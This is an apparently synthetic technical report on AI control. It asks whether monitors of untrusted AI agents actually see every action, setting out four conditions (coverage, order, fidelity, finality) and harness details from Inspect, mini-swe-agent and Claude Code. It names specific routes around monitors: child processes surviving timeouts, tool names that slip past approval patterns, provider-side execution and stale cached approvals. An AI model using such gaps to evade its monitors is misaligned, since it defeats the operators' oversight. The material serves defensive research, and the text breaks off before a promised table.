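# The action-chokepoint assumption in AI control experiments

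## AI agents, monitors and the rule that every access is checked

The action-chokepoint assumption is that every action of an untrusted AI model passes through a monitor before it runs. It comes up in AI control, a branch of AI safety research on how to use a capable model safely even if it works against its operators. A model is untrusted when its operators do not rule out that it acts against them, so even a perfectly well-behaved model can be untrusted. A monitor is a person, a program or a second model that judges what an AI agent proposes or does.

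Control experiments often report how many of a model's harmful actions a monitor caught. This figure doesn't show whether every action had to pass through the monitor. A monitor can only catch actions that reach it, and whether an action reaches it depends on how the experimenters connected the model, its tools and the computer, not on the monitor's skill.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes control protocols as safety measures that should hold up even when an AI system deliberately tries to subvert them. Researchers test a protocol with a red team, people who play the adversary, using stand-in models and simulated environments. In its account of open research problems, AISI explains that such an environment contains a legitimate main task, such as software engineering, and a side task that a misaligned model might attempt. The exercise should yield evidence that models would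 be unable to cause catastrophic harm even if they schemed. That claim covers every route open to the model, so a catch rate measured on one route is not enough to support it.

### The agent loop

A language model by itself produces text. It becomes an agent when surrounding software, often called the harness or runtime, turns some of that text into action. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex CLI, a coding agent from OpenAI that runs on the user's own machine:

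1. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, its own instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model.
2. The model answers with a final message or with a tool call, a structured request that the harness do something, such as run a command.
3. The harness executes the tool call and appends the output to the prompt.
4. The harness queries the model again with the longer prompt, and so on until the model produces a message for the user instead of a tool call.

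In Bolin's example, a user asks the model to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model requests a command that prints the file, the harness runs it, and the text goes into the next prompt. The turn ends when the model reports that it has added the diagram. A turn can contain hundreds of tool calls, and its main output is often the changed files on the machine rather than the closing message.

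*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes nearly the same loop for a more open-ended class of assistants, which run in the user's environment and can be extended by users with third-party add-ons. In this version, an outer loop waits for events, which can be messages from a person or scheduled triggers. A round of tool calls may therefore begin without a message from a person.

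### Blocking and recording

Monitoring can happen at several points in this loop. A monitor can check a proposed tool call before the harness runs it, watch the tool while it runs, or check the output before it goes back into the prompt. The monitor can also be a person who reads the whole transcript later. A monitor can block an action only if the software waits for its verdict and drops the action when the monitor rejects it. Otherwise, it can only record what happens and perhaps raise an alarm.

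Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, contains both arrangements. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a language-model classifier evaluates an action before it executes and can block it. A separate probe scans what the tools return and adds a warning to the agent's prompt if the content looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. The difference is clearest when the agent delegates work to a subagent. A check at the moment of delegation can deny the handover, and the same classifier screens the subagent's individual actions as it works. When the subagent finishes, another check reviews everything it did, but this check can only attach a warning because the actions have already been carried out.

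Checks before execution are common outside the laboratory. *Tether* (2026), which presents a monitor for agents that work in a terminal, notes that many production harnesses have a second model review proposed commands before they run. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a Singaporean governance framework that calls for human approval at significant checkpoints, especially before sensitive actions. The four triggers for approval are high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, outlier behaviour and user-defined boundaries. Other actions need no approval, so a deployment can follow the framework while taking most of its actions without human review.

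A "caught" action in a result is one that never ran if the monitor blocks actions, but one that ran and was discovered if the monitor only records them. Discovery may be good enough when the action was an edit to a file under version control, which the operators can restore, but they can't take back a sent email. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes another monitoring system for coding agents, which blocks actions, and explicitly contrasts it with approaches that observe events and react afterwards.

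### What happens underneath a tool call

Four operating system concepts explain why one tool call may not be a single action. A process is a running program with its own memory. The shell is a program that reads text commands and starts other programs as processes. The kernel is the core of the operating system and controls files, devices and network connections for all processes. A process gets access to these by making a system call, which is a request to the kernel, for example to open a file.

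Suppose an agent proposes to run a project's tests. The monitor receives one short command, but the shell starts a test runner, which may start a dozen helper processes. These read configuration files, write temporary ones and perhaps fetch a package over the network. Together they can make thousands of system calls that don't appear in the proposed command. *Kairos* (2026) says that monitors placed where the harness dispatches tools receive only the actions an agent declares. *Tether* attributes the difficulty to the shell command itself, because earlier monitors for agents relied on structured calls with known meanings and explicit targets, and a line of shell text has neither. Some designs therefore check the system calls instead.

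Pirch and colleagues liken the language model to an untrusted user, the runtime to the kernel, and the tools to system calls. The analogy helps here up to a point, because an ordinary process can reach the disk only through the kernel, whereas a tool call can start a process that keeps making requests without going back through the runtime. The runtime therefore does not automatically have a kernel's control over those later requests.

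Even a boundary beneath the tool call may not cover every tool. Codex has a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network connections a command can reach. Bolin notes that it applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from outside servers run without it and have to enforce their own limits.

### The reference monitor

Computer security researchers faced this problem half a century ago. The US Air Force had asked a panel how people with different security clearances could share one computer, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the panel's findings. Until then, the main defence had been to keep outsiders away from the machine. The panel instead assumed a malicious user who already had legitimate access and was allowed to write and run programs. An untrusted coding agent is in much the same position, because its operators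 have given it access to their system and a shell.

The panel's answer was the reference monitor. Under this concept, the system validates every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of what the user or program may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that puts the concept into practice:

- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must always be invoked.
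- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness one can assure.

He thought the first requirement was obviously necessary, because nobody can rely on a mechanism that the user can alter. His explanation of the second is the most relevant here. If the system suspends validation for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be shown to be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. The third requirement supports the other two, because without complete analysis nobody can know that the mechanism works in all cases and that nothing bypasses it.

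Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial system, the HIS 635 computer with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, a simple form of reference monitoring. But to read or write data on a device, the program had to call the operating system's supervisor, and most of the supervisor ran with the memory check switched off, so the check was not always invoked. Anderson argued that the supervisor could not itself serve as the monitor, because GCOS III and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify, and testers had broken into it several times.

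A language model used as a monitor is far too large to meet the size requirement, because nobody can test a large neural network completely. The code that holds each tool call, passes it to the model and enforces the answer can be small. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing the rules that an agent's tool calls must satisfy, partly meets this aim by checking calls with a compact core whose functions come with mathematical proofs. It still depends on a trusted compiler and runtime, and according to the paper, the monitor and the path by which calls reach it need protection from modification. Pirch and colleagues found weaker protection in four popular agents, all of which enforced file access at the same privilege level at which they processed input. The access check was therefore no better protected than the component it was meant to restrict.

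Since 1975, the requirement that a monitor always be invoked has also been called complete mediation: the system must check every access to every object for authority. This includes accesses during start-up, crash recovery, shutdown and maintenance, which designers tend to forget when they focus on normal operation. The principle requires a reliable way to identify the source of each request. It also requires designers to be suspicious of stored results. Checking once and storing the result makes a system faster, but if someone's authority changes, the stored result is wrong until the system updates it.

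That last warning applies to current designs. *AgentBouncer* caches its model's decisions for the rest of the run and can extend a permission from one resource to everything beneath a folder that contains it. This spares the model from having to judge many near-identical requests, but it means that a later access may rest on a decision about a different file.

### Being invoked and judging well

The share of harmful actions that a blocking monitor stops is the share that reaches it multiplied by the share of those it recognises. A monitor that recognises 89 per cent of the harmful actions it receives will stop 89 per cent of all harmful actions if every one reaches it, but only 44.5 per cent if half bypass it. Its measured recognition rate is 89 per cent in both cases.

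Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test of the company's own product in which the human check was always invoked but usually failed. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. All 1,053 paid professional testers had to answer the prompt, but only 143 of them (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after fifty or more prompts. The automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent). It did worse on an earlier, harder sample, which was small but came from real sessions, missing 17 per cent of 52 cases in which the agent had overstepped what its user wanted.

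Both classifier figures cover only actions the classifier reviewed, and in ordinary use it doesn't review most actions. Anthropic explains that fixed rules allow tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches, and that edits inside the project folder also proceed without a classifier call. This is reasonable, since a user can review those edits through version control. Whether it breaks complete mediation depends on what counts as the monitor. If the monitor includes the fixed rules, every action gets some check, though often a crude one. If the monitor is only the classifier whose catch rate appears in the results, most actions bypass it, and by Anderson's argument the exempt tools and the rules that exempt them also need to be verified.

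Users' settings also affect which actions are checked. In June 2026, by Anthropic's count, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written rules that allowed certain shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off entirely. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules, which would allow arbitrary code to run, because those commands would otherwise skip the classifier. Narrower rules still apply before the classifier does. Two people can therefore use the same classifier, with the same measured accuracy, but have it check quite different amounts of their agents' work.

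A monitor can also fail when it checks every call, and better routing would not help. *Agenra* notes that a monitor that follows written rules cannot enforce a requirement that the policy's writers left out. And if a compromised directory supplies the wrong address for a recipient, a monitor that looks the address up there will approve the wrong recipient while following its rules correctly.

Researchers can estimate how good a monitor's judgement is by showing it many actions and counting its mistakes. They can't test whether the monitor is always invoked in the same way, because any action that bypassed it would be missing from its log. Anderson had a related complaint about the "tiger teams" of his day, experts hired to break into systems. Their results depended heavily on who was on the team, and when a team failed to get in, the system's security was still unknown. The same objection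 applies to a red team in a control experiment if its failures are the only evidence that nothing bypasses the monitor. Better evidence comes from how the experiment is built: which component starts processes, what those processes can reach, and whether anything can run before the monitor returns its verdict.

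## The assumption stated as four conditions

To tell whether an experiment relies on the action-chokepoint assumption, one has to define what an action is and when it has happened. Suppose a coding agent proposes a command that builds a documentation site, and the monitor approves it. The command starts several programs, which turn text files into web pages and put them where the team's web server can serve them. The agent has made one tool call, but the team cares about what its readers get. The assumption is therefore easier to test when stated in terms of effects.

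### Effects and commit points

An effect is a change to files, services or the outside world that results from a tool call, immediately or later. Its commit point is the moment after which the agent's side can no longer undo it on its own. This definition follows Khan (2026), *Stop Means Stop*, a study of approval gates, cancellation and timeouts in agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents. Khan counts an effect as executed once it passes this point, for instance when a tool hands an email over for delivery or sends the request that captures a payment. Neither asking for permission nor the computation leading up to the action counts as execution.

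The commit point is less obvious for files. A page the agent writes to a private temporary folder hasn't committed, because the agent can still delete it. Once the page is in the folder that the web server reads, a colleague may have opened it, and deleting it won't undo that. A cautious rule is to place the commit point at the earliest moment when anyone or anything outside the agent's side could have acted on the change.

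Some actions have more than one commit point. A shop may authorise a card payment first and capture the money later, and a large upload may need a separate call to complete it. Khan treats each phase as an effect with its own decision. If the monitor approves the authorisation but later rejects the capture, the authorisation still stands until someone cancels it with a further action.

### Coverage, order, fidelity and finality

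With these two terms, the assumption comes apart into four conditions:

- Coverage: every effect traces back to something submitted to the monitor.
- Order: the monitor decides before the effect reaches its commit point.
- Fidelity: the system executes what the monitor judged, in the state in which the monitor judged it, and only as often as the monitor approved.
- Finality: after a rejection or a stop, no further effect of the rejected or stopped work lands.

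The division into four conditions is this report's own, but its parts have precedents. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proves that a monitored agent will keep within its operator's rules even if the model is adversarial. The proof depends on an explicit assumption, part of which is that every relevant event reaches the monitor before execution and that nothing executes the event after the monitor denies it. This combines coverage, order and finality, which are worth separating because a system can satisfy one and fail another.

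Coverage by itself is a weak condition. If the monitor approves a script, everything the script writes traces back to that approval, even if the monitor never read the script. Coverage fails when an effect has no submission behind it, for example because the developers forgot to route one tool through the monitor. Even with coverage, a submission may lack the detail the monitor needs to apply the policy. In the main example that David and colleagues use, an agent tests a client's website and may send only two kinds of web request, GET and HEAD. A monitor in the kernel can learn where a connection goes, but if the connection is encrypted, it can't tell a GET from a POST, so it can't apply the rule even though every request passes through it.

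Order is a comparison of two times. For an effect *e*, let *d(e)* be the time at which the monitor decides on the submission behind *e*, and *c(e)* the time at which *e* reaches its commit point. Order holds if

*d(e)* < *c(e)* for every effect *e*.

The order condition fails if an effect commits while the monitor is still deciding, even if the monitor later approves it. But the formula doesn't restrict when a program may start. A monitor could let the build run in a private folder and judge the finished pages before they go to the web server, which would give it more to judge than the command alone.

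Timestamps can show that the decision preceded the effect in one run. To enforce this order in every run, Khan puts a small wrapper around each tool. The wrapper requests a release and performs the external action only after receiving it, so an effect that goes through the wrapper can't precede its decision.

Fidelity has three parts. The first two concern what the monitor judged and the state in which it judged it. If a colleague edits the build script after the approval, the build runs something the monitor never read. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that guards against one version of this problem. The system works out which object a name refers to before it decides, then checks at the time of use that the operation reaches the same object.

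The third part is the count. *Agenra* uses up an approval before the tool runs, so one approval can't cover two runs. After a crash or a retry, this works only if the system recognises a repeated request as the same one. Khan's gate does so with a key that stays the same when the framework repeats a step. The gate will miss a repeat if the software makes a new key for each attempt, and it will wrongly refuse an action that shares a key with a different, earlier one. The choice of key also matters for the first part of fidelity, because a key made from the word "refund" and an order number doesn't change with the amount, whereas a hash of all the arguments does.

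Finality is separate from order because a monitor can decide in time without its decision taking effect. If it rejects the build at 10:00 and the pages still appear at 10:01, the decision came before the commit point but had no effect. The condition also covers an operator who stops work that the monitor had approved. If the agent handed over an email before the stop and it arrives afterwards, finality still holds because the email had already committed. Zhou and Zhang similarly note that revoking an agent's credential doesn't cancel a request the agent has already submitted to a service.

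The finality condition must also specify what the monitor rejects. *AgentBouncer* can deny a single system call and let the rest of the tool continue, so the agent can still finish a harmless task. Finality then applies to the denied call, whereas under a monitor that rejects whole commands, it applies to everything the command would have done.

### A documentation build that meets all four

In the simplest case, the agent proposes the command `make docs`. Nobody else is working in the project folder, and the build leaves no program running after it finishes. The monitor receives the command, the build script and the source pages.

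| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The agent proposes the command, and the harness holds it |
| 10:00:04 | The monitor approves one run |
| 10:00:05 | The harness starts the build |
| 10:00:06 to 10:00:20 | The build writes pages to a private temporary folder |
| 10:00:21 | The build moves the finished pages to the web server's folder |
| 10:00:22 | The last build process exits |
| 10:00:23 | The harness returns the output to the agent |

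The temporary files never reach a commit point, because the agent's side could have deleted them at any time before the move. The only effect that commits is the new version of the site, at 10:00:21.

Coverage holds because the new site traces back to the command the harness submitted. Order holds because the monitor decided at 10:00:04, with 17 seconds to spare. Fidelity holds because the script and the source pages didn't change after the monitor read them, and the build ran once.

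Finality also holds in this run, but only because the monitor didn't reject anything and nobody stopped the build. A test suite in which every action is approved and runs to completion can't reveal a failure of finality, so an experimenter who wants evidence for it needs two more runs. In one, the monitor rejects the command at 10:00:04, and the harness drops it without starting a process. In the other, the operator presses stop at 10:00:12. The harness ends every build process and reports at 10:00:13 that the work has stopped, and the web server keeps serving the old pages.

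### Khan's four clauses

Khan arrived at a similar list by asking what operators expect when they press a button marked "reject" or "cancel". Khan states these expectations as a contract with four clauses, one for each kind of control. None of the six frameworks in the study satisfied all four.

| Clause | Requirement | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| B1, approval | No gated effect of the run executes between the pause and the decision | Order |
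| B2, rejection | A rejected effect never executes | Finality |
| B3, resumption | Each logical effect executes at most once | Fidelity, as to the count |
| B4, cancellation and timeout | Once the caller has observed the stop, no further effect of the run lands | Finality |

B1 and order nearly match. B1 covers the whole run, so on a literal reading it also forbids an effect that the monitor already approved from occurring while the agent waits for a different decision. Order would allow this, because each effect has to wait only for its own decision.

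Khan states coverage as a contract separate from the four clauses. It requires every operation with side effects to obtain a release first, and the proposed gate's guarantees are conditional on it. That separation seems right, because the four clauses describe what should happen to effects the gate controls, and no clause of this kind can bring a forgotten tool under its control.

The clauses also leave out most of fidelity. B3 limits repetition, but no clause covers whether the world is still in the state the monitor judged. Khan expressly excludes a related problem, in which a parallel branch reads data during a pause and plans from information that the pending decision will make out of date. Any resulting action still has to pass the gate, but the gate doesn't check whether the information behind it is current.

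Neither list promises that a decision will ever come. If the approver goes home, the build waits, and no clause or condition has failed.

### The containment formula

The four conditions concern whether the monitor gets to decide. They are silent on which effects the operator wants to permit. Zhou and Zhang connect the permission to the controls in a single formula:

α(E(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

Its parts are easiest to read from the inside out:

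- P is the policy that the user or organisation approved.
- M(P) stands for the credentials and enforcement rules that put P into practice.
- E(M(P)) is the set of effects that those controls allow.
- α translates these concrete effects into the policy's vocabulary, so that a particular transmission to a mail server becomes "send this document to this person".
- ⟦P⟧ is the set of effect sequences, in that vocabulary, that the policy permits.
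- The sign ⊆ means that everything on its left must also belong to the set on its right.

In the survey's example, a user allows an agent to send a summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues the agent a general credential for sending mail. The mail service checks the credential and finds it valid. The controls therefore allow a message to Bob, which α translates into a disclosure that the policy doesn't permit, so the formula fails. It fails even if the agent only writes to Alice, because E(M(P)) contains everything the controls allow, not just what the agent did.

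The containment requires only that whatever the controls allow is permitted. Controls that also block some permitted work satisfy it but reduce usefulness, and controls that block everything satisfy it trivially.

For rules about sequence, finality or running totals, such as a purchase limit that two agents share, α and ⟦P⟧ have to range over whole histories. A published page alone, for example, doesn't show whether an approval came first. Zhou and Zhang add that software can check the formula automatically only if the policy and the tool descriptions are in a sufficiently simple logic, α includes every resource that a call might reach, and the system confines execution so that no effect avoids the controls. The last requirement is coverage again, because a calculation that starts from the controls will miss any change the build can make without meeting one.

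### What a monitor that can halt a program can enforce

Even a monitor that meets all four conditions and never misjudges an action can't enforce every policy. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out the limits for mechanisms that watch a program's steps and terminate the program if its next step would break the policy. Reference monitors and firewalls belong to this class. Schneider showed that a policy they can enforce must have three features:

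1. One can judge each execution on its own, without comparing it with other executions that might have happened.
2. If a partial execution breaks the policy, no continuation can repair it.
3. Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call such policies safety properties, a technical term for requirements that some specified bad thing never happens. "The build never writes outside its output folder" is a safety property, because the monitor can halt the build at the first forbidden write. "The build eventually deletes its temporary files" isn't one, because however long the files have been there, the build might still delete them at the next step, so the monitor can never establish a violation.

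Access control passes this test, but a strict ban on information flow doesn't. Whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different, and a monitor that watches only one execution can't observe that. In practice, designers enforce a stricter rule that guarantees the ban is met but also forbids some harmless behaviour.

Not every safety property is enforceable either. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. A violation would show after a finite time, but the monitor can't prevent it by halting the program, because time keeps passing. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, halting works. In general, the monitor needs enough control over the program to stop it from producing further steps. For an agent, finality therefore requires that ending the agent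 loop also end whatever the loop has started.

Another of Schneider's examples shows how the result depends on coverage. The policy is that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". It switches to "file read" when the program reads a file, and ends the program if it then tries to send a message. This enforces the policy only if the monitor recognises every file read and every way the program can send a message. Schneider warns that some ways of sending may lie deep inside the system. A designer who exempts file reads from monitoring because they change nothing would make the policy unenforceable.

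Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, extends the result to agents that use tools. The monitor in Ray's model is a gate that must decide before an irreversible action commits and must never interfere with an agent that is following the policy. Such a gate can enforce only safety properties, and only those whose violations it can recognise from its own records. For example, it can cap the money sent to any one recipient in a day by keeping a running total. It can't enforce "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation", because it can't take back a payment it has let through, and blocking the payment may stop an agent that was about to confirm.

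A monitor that can hold an effect and release it later could keep the payment back until the confirmation arrives. *Kairos* uses this ability to delay decisions until the monitor has enough information. Order still holds, because the payment commits only on release. Holding an effect doesn't work when the agent needs the real result to continue, as when it requests a web page, so the monitor has to decide on those requests before they go out. The monitor must also tell the agent about a refusal, or the agent will carry on as if the payment had gone through.

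### Accuracy, tampering, logs and unwatched runs

All four conditions can hold for a monitor that approves everything. Ray treats errors of judgement separately, first assuming that the gate always answers the questions in its policy correctly and then considering judges that make mistakes. Enforcing a payment cap takes only arithmetic, but enforcing a rule against emailing personal data to strangers requires a judgement about each message, which will produce some misses and false alarms. Ray also points out that blocking an action changes what the agent proposes next, so error rates measured on a fixed list of actions may not hold in a live run. *Agenra* similarly verifies that an approval exists but assumes the reviewer judged correctly.

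Resistance to tampering, the first of Anderson's requirements, is also separate from the four conditions. Suppose an agent tidying up old configuration files accidentally overwrites the monitor's rules. Every later command still goes to the monitor before it runs, but the monitor no longer applies the rules the operators wrote. Decisions need protection too. Khan's gate accepts a decision only if it carries a cryptographic tag made with a secret key, so a program without the key can't forge an approval.

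A complete log isn't control either, because recording an effect doesn't stop it. In Khan's tests, each tool made a log entry exactly at its commit point, and the entries showed which effects had happened too early. A gate could also decide on every effect in time but keep no history for auditors. It would still need some memory, since it can't refuse a repeated action without a record of the first. Khan's gate can therefore save each release to disk before announcing it, so that the record survives a restart.

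Finally, a company may run the same model in places where nobody watches it. For example, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks turned off. These sessions aren't evidence that the checks fail in the other sessions, and even perfect checks there wouldn't cover these. But if a monitored agent starts a second agent without a monitor, the second agent's effects result from the first agent's tool call, so the four conditions apply to them.

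## Where the assumption sits in one-shot code tasks and multi-step shell tasks

In a one-shot code task, the model submits a single program, and a monitor reviews it before anyone accepts it. In a multi-step shell task, the model issues a series of commands in a computer environment and gets each result before choosing the next command. Both designs can make the model wait for a verdict, but they differ in how much happens afterward.

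This comparison is based on how general coding benchmarks, agent harnesses and evaluation frameworks work, so it applies to a particular control study only if that study's software works the same way.

### One program and one review

A one-shot code task adds a review to an ordinary coding benchmark:

1. The model receives a problem and writes a program.
2. The monitor reads the program and approves or rejects it.
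3. An approved program becomes the answer. The experimenters replace a rejected one, for example with a program from a weaker model that they trust.
4. A grader runs the answer against a set of tests and records the score.

The last step usually happens in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes. For HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems, NVIDIA gives a configuration with no network access, 256 megabytes of memory and a thirty-second time limit. UK AISI's *Sandboxes*, part of the documentation for its open-source evaluation framework Inspect, has a similar example in which the grader runs `solution.py` for up to thirty seconds and marks the answer wrong if it times out.

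The action-chokepoint assumption holds here because of the experiment's design. The model has no tools, and its program has no effect unless it is run. Only the grader runs programs, and it gets them from the review. Every program is therefore reviewed before it can run, however good or bad the monitor is, and a rejected program has no later effects because it never runs.

Fidelity may not hold even though the grader runs the same text that the monitor read, because what the text does depends on the libraries around it. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* warns that a container image's name, such as `python:3.12-bookworm`, can refer to a different image after its publisher releases an update. Experimenters can prevent this by fixing the exact version. The software may also repeat a command if the sandbox doesn't answer in time. UK AISI advises sandbox developers to allow at most two retries, so one approval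 could lead to three runs. That makes no difference to a program that sorts and prints a list, but a program that adds a line to a file may add it three times.

### Approving a text and approving its executions

Suppose the task is to write a function that removes duplicate customer records. The model's function groups the records by email address and keeps the newest in each group. It passes the tests, which contain six records that all have email addresses, and the monitor does not flag it.

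A company then uses the function on its real customer list, where people who ordered by phone have no email address. The function treats them all as one customer and deletes all their records except the newest. The function's code hasn't changed since the review, and nobody meant any harm.

The effects of running a program depend on its input and on the state of the machine, including its files, libraries and permissions. The grader checks the program on a few inputs, starting from the same clean state each time. To approve every later execution, the monitor would have to establish that the effects are acceptable for every input and state in which anyone will run the program. It usually has no way of knowing what those will be.

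Reviewing the text does have an advantage over watching the program run, because a reviewer can consider branches that no test reaches. The mechanisms in Schneider's analysis observe only the steps of one execution, but they have access to the actual values. A careful reader might have asked what happens when the address is blank, and a monitor at run time could have detected that the function was about to delete 4,000 records.

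The catch rate in a one-shot task therefore measures how well the monitor judges text. It can support a claim about deployment if later runs of the code resemble the grader's, but they often don't when other people or a scheduler run it.

### The shell loop with a check in it

The multi-step design is easiest to follow in a very small agent, such as mini-swe-agent, which comes from the Princeton and Stanford team behind SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues. Gulati (2025), in *Notes on mini-swe-agent*, puts its core loop at 100 lines. According to the project's own description on PyPI, *Nano SWE Agent*, the agent's only tool is bash, a common Linux shell.

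With a blocking monitor added, the loop looks like this:

```
history = [task]
while steps remain:
    proposal = model(history)
    if proposal is a final answer:
        leave the loop
    verdict = monitor(proposal, history)
    if verdict is "approve":
        output = run(proposal, time_limit)
    else:
        output = "rejected, because ..."
    add proposal and output to history
grade(environment)
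destroy(environment)
```

An agent repairing a date function might search for the function, print the file, edit a line and run the tests. Each of these four actions is a separate pass through the loop and receives its own verdict.

A check is easy to add between the model proposing a command and the command running, because the harness, not the model, executes it. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, according to AISI, so the code that waits for the check's result needn't run in the same container as the agent's commands.

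The assumption is in the line that calls `run`. When that call returns, the loop records the output and moves on, as if all the command's effects had happened by then. If they have, each effect closely follows a check on the command that caused it. If a process outlives the call, its effects can occur several steps later, while the monitor is checking something else. Coverage and order still hold, because the monitor approved the original command, but it can't evaluate the effects in the state in which they occur.

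The delay can also come before execution. OpenHands, another agent framework, analyses proposed actions for safety and can hold them for confirmation. The agent's next step executes any waiting actions before it does anything else. The longer an action waits, the more time there is for the files it uses to change.

### What the monitor receives

In Inspect, a person or program called an approver decides what happens to a tool call. According to UK AISI's *Tool Approval*, the approver receives the model's message, the tool call, a formatted view of the call and the conversation history. It can approve, reject or modify the call, pass it to another approver, or end the run.

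Inspect guards against executing a call that differs from the approved one. It rebuilds the arguments from the approved version and runs the tool with those. If an approver alters the original call in place instead of returning a new one, the call doesn't run. An approver can change the arguments but can't substitute a different tool.

This protection covers only the text of the call. Suppose the agent proposes `python migrate.py`. If the agent wrote the script two steps earlier, its contents are in the history, but if the script came with the project and the agent never printed it, the monitor has only a file name. This is one reason *AgentBouncer* checks system calls instead.

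Experimenters can give the monitor more context. Inspect lets a tool attach context to its calls, so an editing tool could show the text around a proposed change. The standard view for bash only formats the command. A custom view could add the contents of any script the command names, though that script may load other files.

The history can have gaps too. By default, Inspect's built-in sandboxes keep only the last 10 megabytes of a command's output and drop the beginning without raising an error. Few commands print that much, but a long build might.

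### Which calls reach the monitor

When approval is on, Inspect rejects any call that no rule matches, which is a sensible default for coverage. But the rules may still let most calls bypass the monitor. In one of UK AISI's examples, a person must approve shell and Python calls, and a final rule automatically approves everything else. The pattern `*bash` matches a tool called `bash` but not one called `bash_helper`, so the same final rule would automatically approve calls to `bash_helper`.

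An agent whose only tool is a shell avoids this problem because there is only one route to check. Other tools add routes, some of which bypass the harness. Inspect can connect to remote tool servers that the model's provider calls while the model is generating its answer. Inspect can't approve those calls, so it raises an error if an approval policy is active. Its code-execution tool can also run Python on the provider's server, as UK AISI's *Standard Tools* describes. A check that the harness makes just before starting a process in the sandbox wouldn't apply to that code.

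Some agents run their own loop and execute tool calls themselves. For these agents, Inspect checks the calls in each model response before it passes the response to the agent, so the log records which calls were approved, not which ones ran. If the monitor approves the first call in a response and rejects the second, Inspect discards both, but the first approval stays in the log. Counting approvals as executed actions will therefore give the wrong total.

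Inspect controls these agents more tightly when they use tools on the host machine, outside the sandbox. Each proposal normally permits one run with the approved arguments, so fidelity also covers the number of runs. In one Codex CLI mode, the model instead proposes a single call that runs a script, and the script calls the tools. The approval policy covers only the call that runs the script. The script's calls to host tools fail by default because each needs a matching proposal. Experimenters can switch off that rule, but then no policy reviews those calls.

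### What survives from one step to the next

mini-swe-agent runs every command as an independent process. A command that changes the working folder therefore has no influence on the next command, which starts in the default folder again. Files do persist, and so can processes that a command leaves running.

Other designs keep one shell open for the whole run. Anthropic's *Bash tool* preserves environment variables and the working folder between commands, and Inspect offers a session tool that does the same. This is convenient for the agent but makes monitoring harder, because `rm -r build` deletes a different folder depending on where the shell is, and the relevant `cd` command may be thirty steps earlier. An agent without a persistent shell has to specify the folder in the command itself, which gives the monitor more of the information it needs in the text it is judging.

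Input to a session can also be a reply to a running program rather than a command, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.tool*. If a package manager prompts for confirmation before removing eleven unused packages, the agent's next proposal may be the single letter `y`. The monitor can judge that reply only if it has the prompt. By default, the tool waits up to thirty seconds for output and returns an empty string if none arrives, so the prompt may not be in the history yet.

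Parallel calls cause the same problem. Inspect treats a tool as supporting parallel execution unless its developer specifies otherwise. If the agent proposes a dependency update and a test run together, the monitor may judge both against the old dependencies, while the tests run against the new ones. The loop above prevents this by running each command before the agent proposes the next one, as long as the command has actually finished by then.

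### What a time limit stops

mini-swe-agent starts its commands with Python's `subprocess.run`. If the time limit expires, this function kills the child process and waits for it to end, according to Python's *subprocess*. The documentation mentions only the child. When Python passes a command to a shell, the child is the shell, and the test runner that the shell started may carry on. Zaharia describes a remedy, which is to start the command in a new session so that Python can end it together with its children.

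mini-swe-agent's developers suggest replacing `subprocess.run` with Docker's command for running programs inside a container, but killing that command from outside doesn't necessarily end the program inside. Inspect therefore distinguishes two kinds of timeout. In the first, the command exceeded its own limit and Docker's timer inside the container ended it. In the second, the sandbox didn't respond, and the command may still be running. Docker may retry in the second case, so an approved command could run twice at the same time. Developers can turn off retries for commands that are unsafe to repeat.

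The experiment normally continues after a timeout. Inspect reports the timeout to the model as an error, and the model can try something else. But the command may have partly run before it timed out, so the model proposes its next action, and the monitor judges it, with the same incomplete information.

### What happens to the environment at the end

Destroying the environment is the most dependable way to stop execution in either design, because a process can't outlive the container it runs in. Inspect gives each task instance its own sandbox and removes it automatically at the end. *SandboxEnv*, a component of another framework, keeps one container for all the commands in a run and destroys it afterwards. *AgentBouncer* waits for every tool execution to finish before it shuts down. This lets approved work complete, but it wouldn't serve as an emergency stop.

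Cleanup can fail or come late. Interrupting Inspect may leave containers behind, and Inspect also has an option to keep them so that researchers can examine them. The grader often needs to look at the environment before it is destroyed. If a build is still writing files at that point, the score may depend on whether it writes them before the grader reads them.

What the container can reach also determines how much the experiment tests. In a container with no network and no shared storage, hardly any effect reaches a commit point during the run, because nobody outside can act on what the agent writes. A monitor that gave its verdict ten seconds after each command would therefore do almost as well as one that gave it before the command ran. To test whether the verdict has to come first, experimenters need an effect that someone else can act on, such as a message to a simulated mail server.

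A study that used Inspect with Docker may still have allowed network access. Inspect's automatically generated configuration turns the network off, but a researcher's own configuration file replaces it entirely, and Docker allows outbound internet access by default.

### The four conditions in both designs

The table applies to setups with a monitor that blocks, a model without tools in the one-shot task, and a grader that starts from a clean container. "By construction" means the condition follows from the order of steps in the design. "Depends on the environment" means the condition holds only if experimenters build the environment to satisfy it.

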